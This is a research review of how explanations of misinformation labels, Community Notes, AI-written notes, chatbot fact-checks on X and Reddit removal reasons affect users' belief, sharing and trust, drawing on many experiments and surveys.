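A simpler form of disclosure is a label that names who judged the post, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes one experiment in which labels from fact-checkers deterred the sharing of false stories better than labels from AI, the public or news media. In another, labels from fact-checkers, the public and algorithms lowered liberals' belief in false information equally well. *Journalistic interventions matter* surveyed 1,003 American adults, who rated fact-checkers' labels as more effective than algorithms'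 labels, though the survey measured opinions rather than the labels' effects. Epstein and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains some of the preference, because people had seen fact-checkers' labels on real platforms and had some idea how good they were, but had little basis for judging an "AI" label.

### When more disclosure lowers trust

A person who dislikes a decision may react to an explanation differently from a bystander. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied this with 103 people in a large online course who had submitted an essay for classmates to grade. The idea came from a university class where students were upset that some teaching assistants had graded more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, then became upset again when they saw their original and adjusted grades side by side.

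On the online course, software combined the classmates' grades and corrected for graders who were too harsh, too generous or careless. Kizilcec randomly varied what learners read next to their final grade. Some read one sentence giving the grade. Others also read how the software made the correction. The rest read all of that and saw each classmate's raw grade and the adjustment to it. Learners had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could tell who had received a clearly lower grade than they expected. Trust is the average answer to four questions about understanding, fairness, accuracy and trust in the graders, on a scale from 0 to 6.

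| What learners saw | Trust, grade lower than expected | Trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the procedure and the raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system less than satisfied ones when they saw only the grade. The gap disappeared when they were shown the procedure, but returned when they were shown the raw grades. Disclosure had no reliable overall effect, and learners who got roughly the grade they expected reacted little to any of it. The averages are rough because each row covers between 30 and 39 people, split across two columns.

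Kizilcec offers two explanations. The raw grades may have confused people, who said they understood the system better when they saw the procedure alone. Or seeing the raw grades may have shifted their attention from whether the method was fair back to the grade they disliked. Both seem possible, and both may also depend on the wording, because the procedural text presented the correction as a remedy for bias. A description that only listed the steps might not have reassured anyone.

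The person who wrote the invented post about the Mill Road bridge resembles a disappointed learner, since software has judged their work unfavorably. Kizilcec's result suggests that a general account of the filter would reassure this person more than the details of the case. But reassurance isn't always what they need. Kizilcec did not check whether the learners who lost trust had received unfair grades, and a learner who can see that one classmate gave a two and everyone else an eight has a reason to complain. Similarly, a link to the council's outdated page might destroy the writer's trust in the filter, with good reason.

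*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) reports an experiment in which extra information about an AI grader made students think it was more accurate, but did not make them more willing to use it for homework or an exam. The activity lasted an hour.

Expectations may also explain why the same disclosure pleases some people and unsettles others. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) studied software that tried to read people's emotions from their writing. Seeing how it worked made some users think it was more accurate and others think it was less accurate. As the title indicates, an explanation can undermine a folk theory that a user was comfortable with.

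Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, studied the software that ranks posts in Facebook's News Feed, which is closer to a misinformation filter. In an online experiment, they compared several ways of explaining it to people. All of the explanations made people more aware of how the feed worked and helped them judge whether it was biased and how much they could control it. They were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct, or whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent. Epstein and colleagues go further in describing the same experiment, saying that such explanations may lower people's ratings of the system's correctness and fairness. Such a drop would be expected if people were learning for the first time that software chooses what they see, and it wouldn't show that their lower ratings were wrong.

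### One stated reason and the rule behind it

Lim and Perrault tested three post-level explanations and a warning with no explanation on 200 American crowd workers, half Democrats and half Republicans. They told participants that a program checked political posts for falsehood, but the program did not exist. Participants first saw two false posts with the warning "This post may be false" and two without it. They then saw a longer feed that mixed flagged posts, each with the program's supposed top reason for the flag, with unlabeled true posts. They could choose to like, comment on or share each post.

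The bare warning reduced intent to comment from 25% to 20%. It also appeared to reduce sharing, though not significantly, and it did not affect likes. Giving reasons had the opposite effect on sharing.

| Label on a false post | Would share | Post suits reader's politics | Post goes against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | | |
| "This post may be false" | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Many similar posts reported as false | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
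| Many other posts by this account reported as false | 4.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Many shares are spreading this post very quickly | 7.5% | 11% | 4.5% |

Each person saw two posts with each label, so the overall figures are based on 400 decisions. Participants intended to share posts ten times with the bare warning and 30 times with the label about fast spread. They saw the bare warning in the earlier part of the experiment, when they had seen fewer posts, so timing could explain some of the difference. But the label about fast spread also did significantly worse than the two others shown alongside it, which timing can't explain. Most of the extra sharing came from people whose politics the post suited.

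A post's fast spread gives readers little reason to doubt it, because true news spreads fast too. It may even count in the post's favor, since it shows that many people found the post worth sharing.

Lim and Perrault had told participants that the same program checked every post and that each label gave only its top reason. If participants had kept this in mind, the reason on the label should have mattered less, because every flag came from the same process. Instead, they seem to have judged the flag by the one reason they could see. "Top reason" implies that there are others, but readers can't weigh reasons they aren't shown. People also expect a stated reason to be enough to justify the decision, so a label that mentions only fast spread suggests to them that the program found nothing else wrong.

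The wording is another possible cause. The other three labels contained the word "false", but the one about fast spread did not. Only its warning symbol and coloured text indicated that the post was doubtful. Lim and Perrault's experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a weak reason from the effect of leaving out a written warning. A label reading "This post may be false. It is spreading unusually fast" would be an easy test.

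Some of the sharing may also have been well meant. Lim and Perrault point out that people can share a flagged post to warn friends about it, and Epstein and colleagues make the same point about their own scores. If so, the labels worked better than the sharing suggests, but nobody asked participants why they would share.

### Reasons about the wording and reasons about the speaker

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, tested fuller reasons, which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote for claims from PolitiFact. The model produced two kinds of explanation, each two or three sentences long. A content explanation covered the claim's wording and structure, such as a neutral tone or emotional language. A social explanation covered who made the claim and where, including the speaker's job, party and record of accuracy. The model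 wrote the two separately because it tended to make them agree when it wrote them together.

In the first experiment, 213 Americans judged eight claims about COVID-19. Those who received explanations judged each claim before and after reading them. The team left out any overall verdict so that people would have to work from the reasons. It also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how useful the explanations were and how well they now understood the AI's decisions.

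| Explanation shown | Claims judged correctly | Usefulness | Understanding of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | | |
| Content only | 73% | 4.39 | 4.00 |
| Social only | 71% | 4.55 | 3.70 |
| Both, agreeing | 85% | 5.74 | 4.66 |
| Both, disagreeing | 61% | 4.84 | 3.67 |

Either kind of explanation helped, and two that agreed helped much more. When the two disagreed, people did no better than with no explanation, yet they rated the pair more useful than either kind alone. Gong and colleagues suspected confirmation bias, since a contradictory pair always contains something that supports what the reader already thought. They checked whether people who saw conflicting explanations were especially likely to stick to their first answer, and found no strong evidence that they were.

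The second experiment, with 231 people from a different crowd-work site, covered politics as well as COVID-19. Participants saw one explanation, gave an answer, then saw the other and answered again. When the explanations agreed, participants were right 69% to 78% of the time, depending on the topic and the order. When the explanations disagreed, participants were right only 22% to 35% of the time. People who saw no explanations were right 48% of the time on COVID-19 and 56% on politics. The team left this group out of its statistical tests and says only that conflicting explanations failed to help.

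People who chose at random between an explanation of why a claim is true and an explanation of why it is false would score about 50%. Participants who scored 22% to 35% therefore sided with the wrong explanation more often than not.

Their comments show that they handled the conflict differently. Some relied more on the speaker's reputation. Others trusted the wording, reasoning that a respected person can still make a badly supported claim. One was "very back and forth" and ended up unsure. Another felt certain of their choice after having "studied many articles about COVID activities".

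Agreement between two explanations is persuasive, but it isn't evidence that either is correct. In a footnote on how they selected claims, Gong and colleagues report that GPT-4o's verdict was right on 44% of claims when its two explanations agreed and on 87% when they disagreed. Unless those figures are reversed, GPT-4o was less accurate when its explanations agreed. The claims used in the experiment must have been more favourable, since people who read agreeing explanations could hardly have reached 85% accuracy otherwise.

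The bridge post was accurate, but its wording and its new, little-followed account would both point toward "false". A reader would then have two reasons to disbelieve it, though neither reason concerns the bridge itself. The gains would probably be smaller on a real feed, because Gong and colleagues kept only people who could show that they had read the explanations, and some of Epstein and colleagues' participants did not notice their labels at all.

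### Putting the refutation on the flag

A label can say what is wrong with the claim instead of describing signals. Barman and Colan (2023) tested this on headlines about COVID-19 in *Does Explanation Matter?*. They argued that platforms usually send readers to a fact-checker's website for the reasons, and that many readers never click. Their 348 American participants each saw ten headlines. Three were true, two were false without a flag, two were false with a flag saying that a fact-checker disputed the claim, and three were false with the same flag plus a refutation copied from the fact-checking site and a link to it. Participants rated how accurate each headline was, how likely they were to share it, and how trustworthy each flag was, all on five-point scales.

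Flags with and without a refutation both made false headlines seem less accurate and reduced the intent to share them. Adding a refutation clearly raised trust in the flag (p = 0.0003) but did not change the intent to share. False headlines also seemed slightly more accurate with a refutation than with a bare flag, though this difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

The last finding is odd, because a refutation should make a false claim harder to believe. Readers may find a refutation easier to argue with than a bare flag. Or, if the same headlines always came with the same kind of flag, as Barman and Colan's description suggests, the three with refutations may have been more plausible to begin with. With only two or three headlines of each type, one convincing falsehood could produce a difference of this size. This problem affects the result for trust less, but some of the copied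 refutations may still have been better than others.

Participants were unlikely to share anything, true or false, so the flags had little room to reduce sharing. Conservative participants trusted both flags less than liberals did, and the refutation did not narrow that gap. The flags also credited a human fact-checker, and people might not trust the same refutation as much if software retrieved it and attached it to a post.

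### Acting on a label without trusting it

People can follow a warning label without trusting its source. *Trust It or Not* (Seo, Xiong and Lee, 2019) compared a fact-checker's warning with warnings credited to machine learning, one of which included a graph of the factors behind the decision. According to Epstein and colleagues, the more detailed warning in the follow-up experiment helped people spot false news but lowered their trust in the system. The details were fabricated and may not have matched the headlines, which could explain the lower trust.

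Epstein and colleagues mention similar results from outside misinformation research. Explanations made people more likely to accept an art recommender's suggestions but no more likely to say they trusted it. In another experiment, people switched their answers to match a machine's more often when it gave explanations, but they didn't report trusting it more. The machine's accuracy affected both their behavior and their reported trust more than any explanation did. Similarly, in the third Elemi study, better sources changed how far people moved toward the verdict but not how much they said they trusted it.

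People answering a questionnaire judge the whole system, but when they decide whether to share a post, they consider one headline and what friends will think of it. Someone who considers a filter unreliable may still hold back a flagged post, because a small doubt is enough when sharing a falsehood is embarrassing and not sharing loses them nothing. Trust is probably more important when acting on the label means giving something up, for example when an author has to delete a post or drop an appeal.

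The label studies differ so much in what they explained and measured that no single verdict on "explanations" covers them.

| Study | What the label explained | Belief | Sharing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | How the system works | Not measured | Discernment perhaps better than with a plain label | No change |
| Lim and Perrault | One signal behind the decision | Not measured | More sharing of false posts if the reason was fast spread | Not measured |
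| Gong and colleagues | The claim's wording, its speaker, or both | More accurate, unless the reasons conflicted | Not measured | Not measured |
| Barman and Colan | Why the claim is false | Slightly worse than with a bare flag | No change | Higher |
| Seo, Xiong and Lee | Factors in the machine's decision | More accurate | Not a main outcome | Lower |

Belief improved most when people received specific reasons that agreed with each other. No explanation clearly reduced the sharing of false posts more than a bare warning did, so there is little evidence for adding one if the only goal is to reduce sharing. Trust rose only when the label gave the argument against the claim. All of the participants were readers judging other people's posts. Kizilcec's learners, who saw a decision about their own work, are the closest these experiments come to people whose own posts were flagged.

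Neither more trust nor more obedience is a good target for a filter that makes mistakes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) proposes a better one, which it calls false trust:

false trust = wrong answers that the user accepted ÷ all answers that the user accepted

If a reader accepts 20 flags and three of them are on accurate posts, false trust is 15%. It is always zero for a system that never errs, like the one in Epstein and colleagues' experiment. In the 2026 study, people accepted more of a language model's answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was highest when explanations argued only for the answer and lowest when people saw points both for and against it. A label that gives both kinds of points on the bridge post might read: "The council's website lists Mill Road bridge as open. That page was last updated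 at 6 p.m. yesterday, so a closure this morning would not appear on it."

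## Explanations from other users and from chatbots

Barman and Colan's flags attributed both the verdict and the refutation to a professional fact-checker. On X, formerly Twitter, the reasons come from volunteer users called contributors, who write short notes with links to sources. X shows some of these notes beneath the posts they discuss. The system, Community Notes, began as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built similar ones.

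Unlike a bare flag, which gives a verdict without a reason, a Community Note explains what is wrong with a post or missing from it. It usually gives no verdict, and readers draw their own conclusion.

### How X chooses which notes to show

A contributor who proposes a note marks the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading" and explains why. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. A majority is not enough. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the algorithm gives higher scores to notes that win support from people whose past ratings have clashed. Put simply, it predicts each rating like this:

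predicted rating = average of all ratings + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Nobody tells the algorithm anyone's politics. It estimates viewpoints from who has rated notes alike, and the result closely matches left and right.

Suppose a contributor proposes the note "The council's website lists this bridge as open" for the invented post about the Mill Road bridge. The average rating is 0.5, the council's supporters have a viewpoint of +0.5 and its critics −0.5, and everyone is equally generous. If all the supporters rate the note helpful and all the critics rate it unhelpful, a slant of 1 accounts for every rating, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The note's helpfulness score is then zero, however many supporters vote. If both sides rate the note helpful, slant can't explain the ratings, and the helpfulness score rises toward 0.5. The real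 algorithm also pulls scores toward zero when there are few ratings. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

A high score would be a mistake here, since the bridge is closed. The algorithm measures agreement across viewpoints, and people on both sides can sincerely agree on a note that relies on an outdated page. Agreement does seem to be a good guide to accuracy on some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

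A Community Note is an unusual post-level explanation because it covers what is wrong with the post but not why X chose to show the note. X also publishes the code and the ratings, so the system-level explanation is much fuller than for most filters, but few people could use it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, ran only the first phase of the algorithm on the full data so that it would finish within a day.

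X never shows readers notes confirming that a post is accurate. *Fact-check?* examined 29,294 posts that users had questioned in early 2026. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on some of these posts, and X displayed none of them, although raters marked them helpful more often than they did the critical notes (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). X paused ratings-based decisions on these notes in March 2022, after raters often answered that the post didn't need a note, and it has still not let them appear publicly. A neighbour with a photograph of the barriers on Mill Road could write a note defending the post, but only other contributors would see it.

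### Whether the reasons or the authors earned the trust

*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) reports an experiment that compared notes with flags on 1,810 Americans, roughly half Biden supporters and half Trump supporters. Each person saw 36 real posts from X, 18 of them misleading. A control group saw the posts alone. Everyone else saw a fact-check on every misleading post, and the kind depended on their group. People rated how much they trusted each fact-check and how misleading each post was, and the researchers converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

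| Shown on misleading posts | Trust in the fact-check | Misleading posts seemed more misleading by | Unmarked accurate posts seemed less misleading by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag credited to expert fact-checkers | 0.59 | 0.071 | 0.052 |
| Flag credited to community fact-checkers | 0.57 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Community Note with reasons | 0.63 | 0.096 | 0.032 |

Readers might trust notes more because they prefer other users to experts, or because notes give reasons. The two flags differ only in who made the judgement, and readers trusted the flag slightly less when it credited other users instead of experts. The community flag and the note both come from other users, but only the note says what is wrong, and trust in it was 0.06 higher. A preference for other users therefore can't explain why readers trusted notes more.

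The note also lacked the flag's warning, so the comparison changed two things at once. To address this, Drolsbach and colleagues ran a follow-up with 675 people, some of whom saw the note together with the community flag. On average, adding the flag made no difference to trust. They combined the two experiments and estimated that reasons alone raised trust by about 0.05, or about a third of a point on the original seven-point scale.

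The results show that reasons raise trust in ordinary users' judgements. Neither experiment credited the same text to experts, so the results don't show whether people would trust experts who gave the same reasons more, less or equally.

Biden supporters trusted the notes more than Trump supporters did (0.68 versus 0.58). Replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust in both groups, regardless of the post's politics.

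| Gain in trust from replacing an expert flag with a note | Post suits reader's politics | Neutral post | Post goes against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden supporters | 0.064 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| Trump supporters | 0.023 | 0.042 | 0.040 |

Trump supporters gained least on false posts that suited them, where a fact-check has most to overcome. But in the follow-up, adding the flag to the note raised trust among Trump supporters by 0.025 and lowered it among Biden supporters by 0.026. A community flag with reasons raised trust more than the same flag without them, by 0.067 among Trump supporters and 0.035 among Biden supporters. Which side gains more from reasons depends on whether the flag stays on the post, so the experiments don't show that reasons work better on one side.

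People who said they rarely relied on fact-checks trusted notes no more than expert flags, so giving reasons did little to raise trust among the people fact-checkers find hardest to reach.

All three fact-checks produced an implied truth effect, making unmarked accurate posts seem less misleading, but the effect was also weakest with notes. Every unmarked post was accurate, as in Epstein and colleagues' experiment, so the weaker effect lowered the notes' overall score. Averaged over misleading and accurate posts, people's judgements improved by 0.064 with notes and 0.061 with expert flags, which is not a significant difference. On X, where most false posts never get a note, readers' greater caution about unmarked posts would probably be an advantage.

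The experiment used only notes that people with differing views had already rated helpful on X, and only a small minority of notes earn that rating. No accurate post carried a flag or a note. Drolsbach and colleagues say researchers still need to test notes of varying quality and warnings on accurate posts. Readers might trust a well-written note with a wrong reason more than a wrong flag, which would make the mistake worse.

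### Notes that software writes

People wrote the notes that Drolsbach and colleagues used, but software now writes about half of the notes that X shows. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Outside developers can run their own AI writers, and a note's detail page shows whether AI wrote it.

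Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, found that their program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those shown. It uses Grok, the language model built into X, to research a post and draft several notes. Other models then discard drafts that raters are unlikely to find helpful or whose sources don't support them. During rating, the program checks a note's scores every minute and can delete it after only three ratings if its prospects are poor. As a result, the Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings.

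Saving volunteers' time is sensible, but each step favours notes that raters will approve. Raters may approve a note because it is accurate, or because it is neutral in tone and cites a familiar newspaper. The program also compares sources with the post, but Miller and colleagues report how often raters approved the notes, not how often the notes were accurate.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters tagged the AI notes more often as citing good sources (58% against 51%) and less often as argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). They also tagged the AI notes more often as unnecessary (37% against 26%), often because the software had mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim.

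The researchers conclude that AI notes got better ratings across the political spectrum. Their own model shows how uneven the advantage was. On the scale from 0 to 1, it is:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × viewpoint − 0.190 × viewpoint²

Negative viewpoint scores are left-leaning and positive ones right-leaning. The advantage of AI notes over human notes is 0.104 for a rater in the centre, 0.10 for a rater at −0.5 and 0.013 for one at +0.5. Beyond about +0.55, human notes do better. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings tied 71% of the time.

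In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then rewrites after contributors rate them and suggest changes. De and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Revision improved them, yet only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. One cause was a shortage of ratings. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, and only 41% of those who had rated a first version came back to rate the second.

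The suggestions show what people object to in a machine's explanation. Four in ten challenged a claim, about a fifth disputed whether the post needed a note, and 7% criticised the sources. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions about sources, a higher share than for any other kind, but only 1% of those based on personal values and 4% of those objecting to the use of AI. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable, so a low adoption rate doesn't by itself mean the software ignored good advice.

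### Asking people you trust

Community Notes shows everyone the same notes. *Leveraging Structured Trusted-Peer Assessments to Combat Misinformation* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and Karger, 2022) describes a small social platform, later named Trustnet, on which people judge posts for one another. It was meant to let each reader decide whose judgement counts.

The research began with a survey of people who read and share news online. The main study reports 192 respondents, and a short companion paper, *Surfacing Trust, Assessment, and Provenance for Better News Sharing* (2022), reports 157. Many respondents already asked friends whether a story was true and expected friends to correct them. Platforms had no button for asking or correcting, so people used comments and likes, which a platform may treat as interest and spread the post further as a result. Some respondents knowingly followed unreliable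 sources. Of these, some wanted false posts removed from their feeds, and others wanted to keep seeing them with a mark.

On Trustnet, readers follow people to see their posts and separately choose whom to trust. The judgements of the people they trust can filter their feed. Anyone can mark a post accurate or inaccurate but must give a reason, and nobody can share a post before judging it. Readers can also ask, under their own name or anonymously, whether a post is accurate. The question goes to the people they trust unless they pick someone else.

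People on Trustnet therefore asked each other whether a post was accurate. They had little reason to ask why a post had disappeared, because their own settings had removed it based on the judgement of someone they had chosen. This arrangement would have suited P13, the Elemi user who objected to a filter that decided for its users.

Fourteen people used the platform for a week, each with at least one acquaintance. They had to read and share at least two posts a day, and the researchers added articles of mixed quality so that some content would be questionable. Participants valued the questions and the judgements, and they set their filters differently. Some viewed everything and occasionally looked specifically at disputed posts, while others saw only what trusted people had confirmed and sometimes looked for the rest. When a headline didn't match its article, some judged the headline and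 others the article. An "inaccurate" label without a reason would have hidden that difference, which is a practical argument for requiring reasons.

Eleven of the 14 participants were Democrats and one was a Republican, and seven others had dropped out. The group is too narrow to settle the worry that people will trust only those who agree with them. The researchers respond that participants did seek out posts that others had questioned or refuted.

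*A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (Jahanbakhsh and Karger, 2024) extends the idea to the rest of the web. The extension shows trusted people's judgements beside a page. It also marks links to other pages, fading any that someone has judged inaccurate and adding a red cross. In a two-week test, 32 people judged two items a day. They disagreed about which topics were most worth checking, and their choices differed from what professional fact-checkers usually cover. On foreign affairs, some wanted to hear from immigrants and from journalists in other countries.

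Both tests focused on readers. Authors would learn less, because Trustnet keeps trust relationships private. If a friend marked an author's post inaccurate, the author could see the reason, but probably not whose feeds had dropped the post. This would resemble a shadow ban, except that individual readers would have imposed it rather than the platform.

### Asking a chatbot under the post

Since March 2025, X users have been able to ask Grok about any post by tagging the chatbot in a reply. The most common message in the first six months was *Is this true?*, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English requests for fact-checks to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. In a later version of the study, the total is 1,555,275.

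*@Grok Is This True?* puts requests like these at only 7.6% of all exchanges with the two bots. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sorted 169,137 Grok prompts by purpose and counted 17.8% as verification, a broader category. Another 36.6% asked for information, such as who is in a picture, and others asked Grok to explain something, make a joke or take a side in an argument. People were asking about the post itself, and none of the study's nine categories covers questions about why X had acted on a post.

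*Fact-check?* examined 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 more closely. About 90% concerned a stated fact, 5% an image or video, and just under 5% a quotation. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Many doubts therefore concern accurate posts, and displayed Community Notes cannot confirm that a post is accurate. More than 84% of the questioned posts had no note of any kind, and only 3.3% displayed one.

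Grok is also much faster. It typically answered within a minute in the 2026 data, whereas Bobek and colleagues found that the first helpful note took a median of 21 hours to appear. But few people see Grok's answers. In their sample, the median reply had 44 views.

The answers are often harder to check than a note with a link. In the 2026 data, only 30% named a source or included a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% offered no evidence.

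Renault and colleagues first compared Grok with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and they agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In a newer version of the study, covering 188 posts, the figures are 57.9% and 59.3%. This suggests that Grok agrees with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker would. That is a respectable result on posts that experts find hard, but it is little help to someone who wants a reliable yes or no. The study tested Grok 3, which X has since replaced.

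In research that Glauser (2026) describes in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, the two bots rated between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading as true. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact. The models did poorly on their own and better when researchers gave them selected evidence.

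Breaking news is the hardest case for chatbots. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented the problem in June 2025, when fake and recycled footage of strikes was circulating. Glauser reports that Grok also blamed a helicopter crash on a transgender pilot who had nothing to do with it. Live search helps only once a reliable source has covered an event, so on the morning the Mill Road bridge closed, a chatbot could make the same mistake as a filter with an outdated fact store.

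Chatbots could also draw effort away from Community Notes. Glauser reports that people submitted substantially fewer notes after Grok joined X in March 2025. The timing suggests a link, but other things on X also changed. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok prompts were no more or less likely to get a helpful note, which suggests that the two systems mostly operate independently.

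Politics affects which chatbot people ask and how they respond to its answer. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' answers made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to an answer when they knew it came from Grok, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. Drolsbach and colleagues had found only a small difference between "experts" and "community", though neither is a product with a famous owner, as Grok is.

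*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) tested accuracy labels from ChatGPT on news headlines. The labels strongly changed how accurate people thought the headlines were, but the size of the change depended on people's politics. When a headline favoured the reader's own side, ratings rose if ChatGPT called it accurate and fell sharply if ChatGPT called it inaccurate. So people did accept unwelcome verdicts from a chatbot, at least in a survey where nobody else could see them change their minds.

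## Reddit: removed posts with and without a stated reason

People who ask Grok about a post are checking somebody else's claim. Reddit offers better evidence about authors, because researchers have surveyed its users within hours of having a post removed and tracked millions of others to see what they did next. The site has more than a million communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators set the rules and decide which posts to remove.

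### How a post disappears

A moderator can remove a post using a personal account or one that the subreddit's whole team shares. Bots handle much of the moderation. The best known, AutoModerator, acts on posts that match patterns the moderators choose, so it is much simpler than a language model.

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reports that Reddit did not automatically notify users when moderators removed their posts. The post stayed on the user's profile page, and the user might learn of the removal only by failing to find it on the subreddit. Moderators who wanted to give a reason could comment under the post, attach a short tag or send a private message, or have AutoModerator do it for them, but many gave no reason. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) reports that a placeholder replaced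 more than 204 million posts in the first half of 2025. The placeholder names the subreddit whose moderators removed the post but gives no reason.

For an author, silent removal is close to a shadow ban, but the author can confirm it by looking for the post on the subreddit. TikTok users who suspect hidden demotion have no check that simple.

Few removals on Reddit concern misinformation. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) lists the stated reasons for about 242,000 of them. More than a third of the removed posts came from users with too little karma, the score users earn from others' votes. Only 2,159 posts, under 1%, lacked a source or contained potential misinformation. Users can solve most of the other problems by earning karma or adding a missing tag, but a user accused of misinformation has to argue about whether the post is true.

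Suppose Millbrook Watch had posted its bridge report to a town subreddit that bars accounts with little karma. AutoModerator would have removed it because of the account's low karma, but without a notice the author would probably still blame the council.

### What authors thought had happened

For their survey, Jhaver and colleagues wrote a program that picked subreddits at random, took the newest post on each, waited at least three hours and checked whether moderators had removed it. If they had, the program sent the author a private message with a link to the post and an invitation to the survey. About 8.2% of those contacted replied, and the team kept 907 responses. Of the respondents, 61% were American, 81% were male and 55% were under 25. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The team neither checked whether the removals were justified nor analysed them by topic.

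About 60% of respondents thought the removal was unfair and 24% thought it was fair. Of the 849 who commented in their own words, 37% did not understand why their post was removed, 29% were frustrated and 18% accepted the decision, with some people in more than one group. Those who accepted the decision hadn't always learned something from it. Some admitted that they hadn't read the rules, but others called themselves trolls, and one kept posting to a forum for fans of the Patriots football team because he hated the team. Only 3% said they now understood better how to post successfully.

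The survey itself was the first notice for 379 of the respondents (42%), who hadn't known about the removal until the invitation arrived.

Users who were given no reason for a removal guessed at one from what they could see. Many remembered similar posts that had stayed up. One concluded from nearly 250 upvotes that the community had enjoyed the post. Another believed that moderators disliked the "edgy" subreddits in the user's posting history. Many users whose political posts had vanished without notice had folk theories, such as that the moderators were politically biased or that a few unelected people were silencing dissent. One wrote that they had "just got punished for disagreeing with the mods' personal opinions." Others thought that moderators kept the rules vague so that they could defend any removal, and one offered an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

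Elemi's users worried about slanted sources, but Reddit users whose posts were removed could blame the moderators, and some of them may have been right. Justin Huang and two collaborators studied removals in more than a hundred subreddits and found political bias in which comments moderators took down, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media feeds echo chambers*. The finding makes the suspicion reasonable in general, but someone whose political post was removed can't tell from it whether a hostile moderator or a karma limit was responsible.

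### What a stated reason changed

About 40% of the survey's respondents (360 people) said they had received an explanation. They were more likely to think the removal was fair, even after the team adjusted for age, education, gender and experience on Reddit. The standardized coefficient was 0.384, or roughly one point on the five-point scale given the spread of answers, which is a large difference for a message that was often ready-made. The coefficient for willingness to post again was 0.088, or about a quarter of a point.

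Explanations improved posters' sense of fairness more when they contained new information, and 64% of recipients said theirs did. Whether the reason came as a comment, a tag or a private message made no measurable difference, nor did whether the poster thought a bot or a person had sent it. Jhaver and colleagues, who had been Reddit moderators themselves, suspect that the perceived sender mattered little because human moderators also paste in prepared text, which reads much like a bot's.

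The one-point difference probably overstates the effect of giving a reason. Many respondents who received no explanation had just learned from a stranger that their post was gone, and rated the removal while still surprised. Moderators may also be more willing to explain removals for clear violations, which users would have found fairer even without a reason.

Users who found the rules clear were more likely to think the removal fair, but those who said they had read the rules beforehand were less likely to. Someone who reads the rules, believes their post follows them and then loses it has better grounds for complaint than someone who never looked. Users who had spent longer writing also found removal less fair, and one who had worked on a post for half an hour was "quite furious". Unexplained removals therefore seem to anger careful users most.

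### What authors did afterwards

People's survey answers may not match what they do later. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to link removal explanations with users' later behaviour. Many explanations taught users about a community's norms, and users who received explanations had lower odds of having future posts removed. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots.

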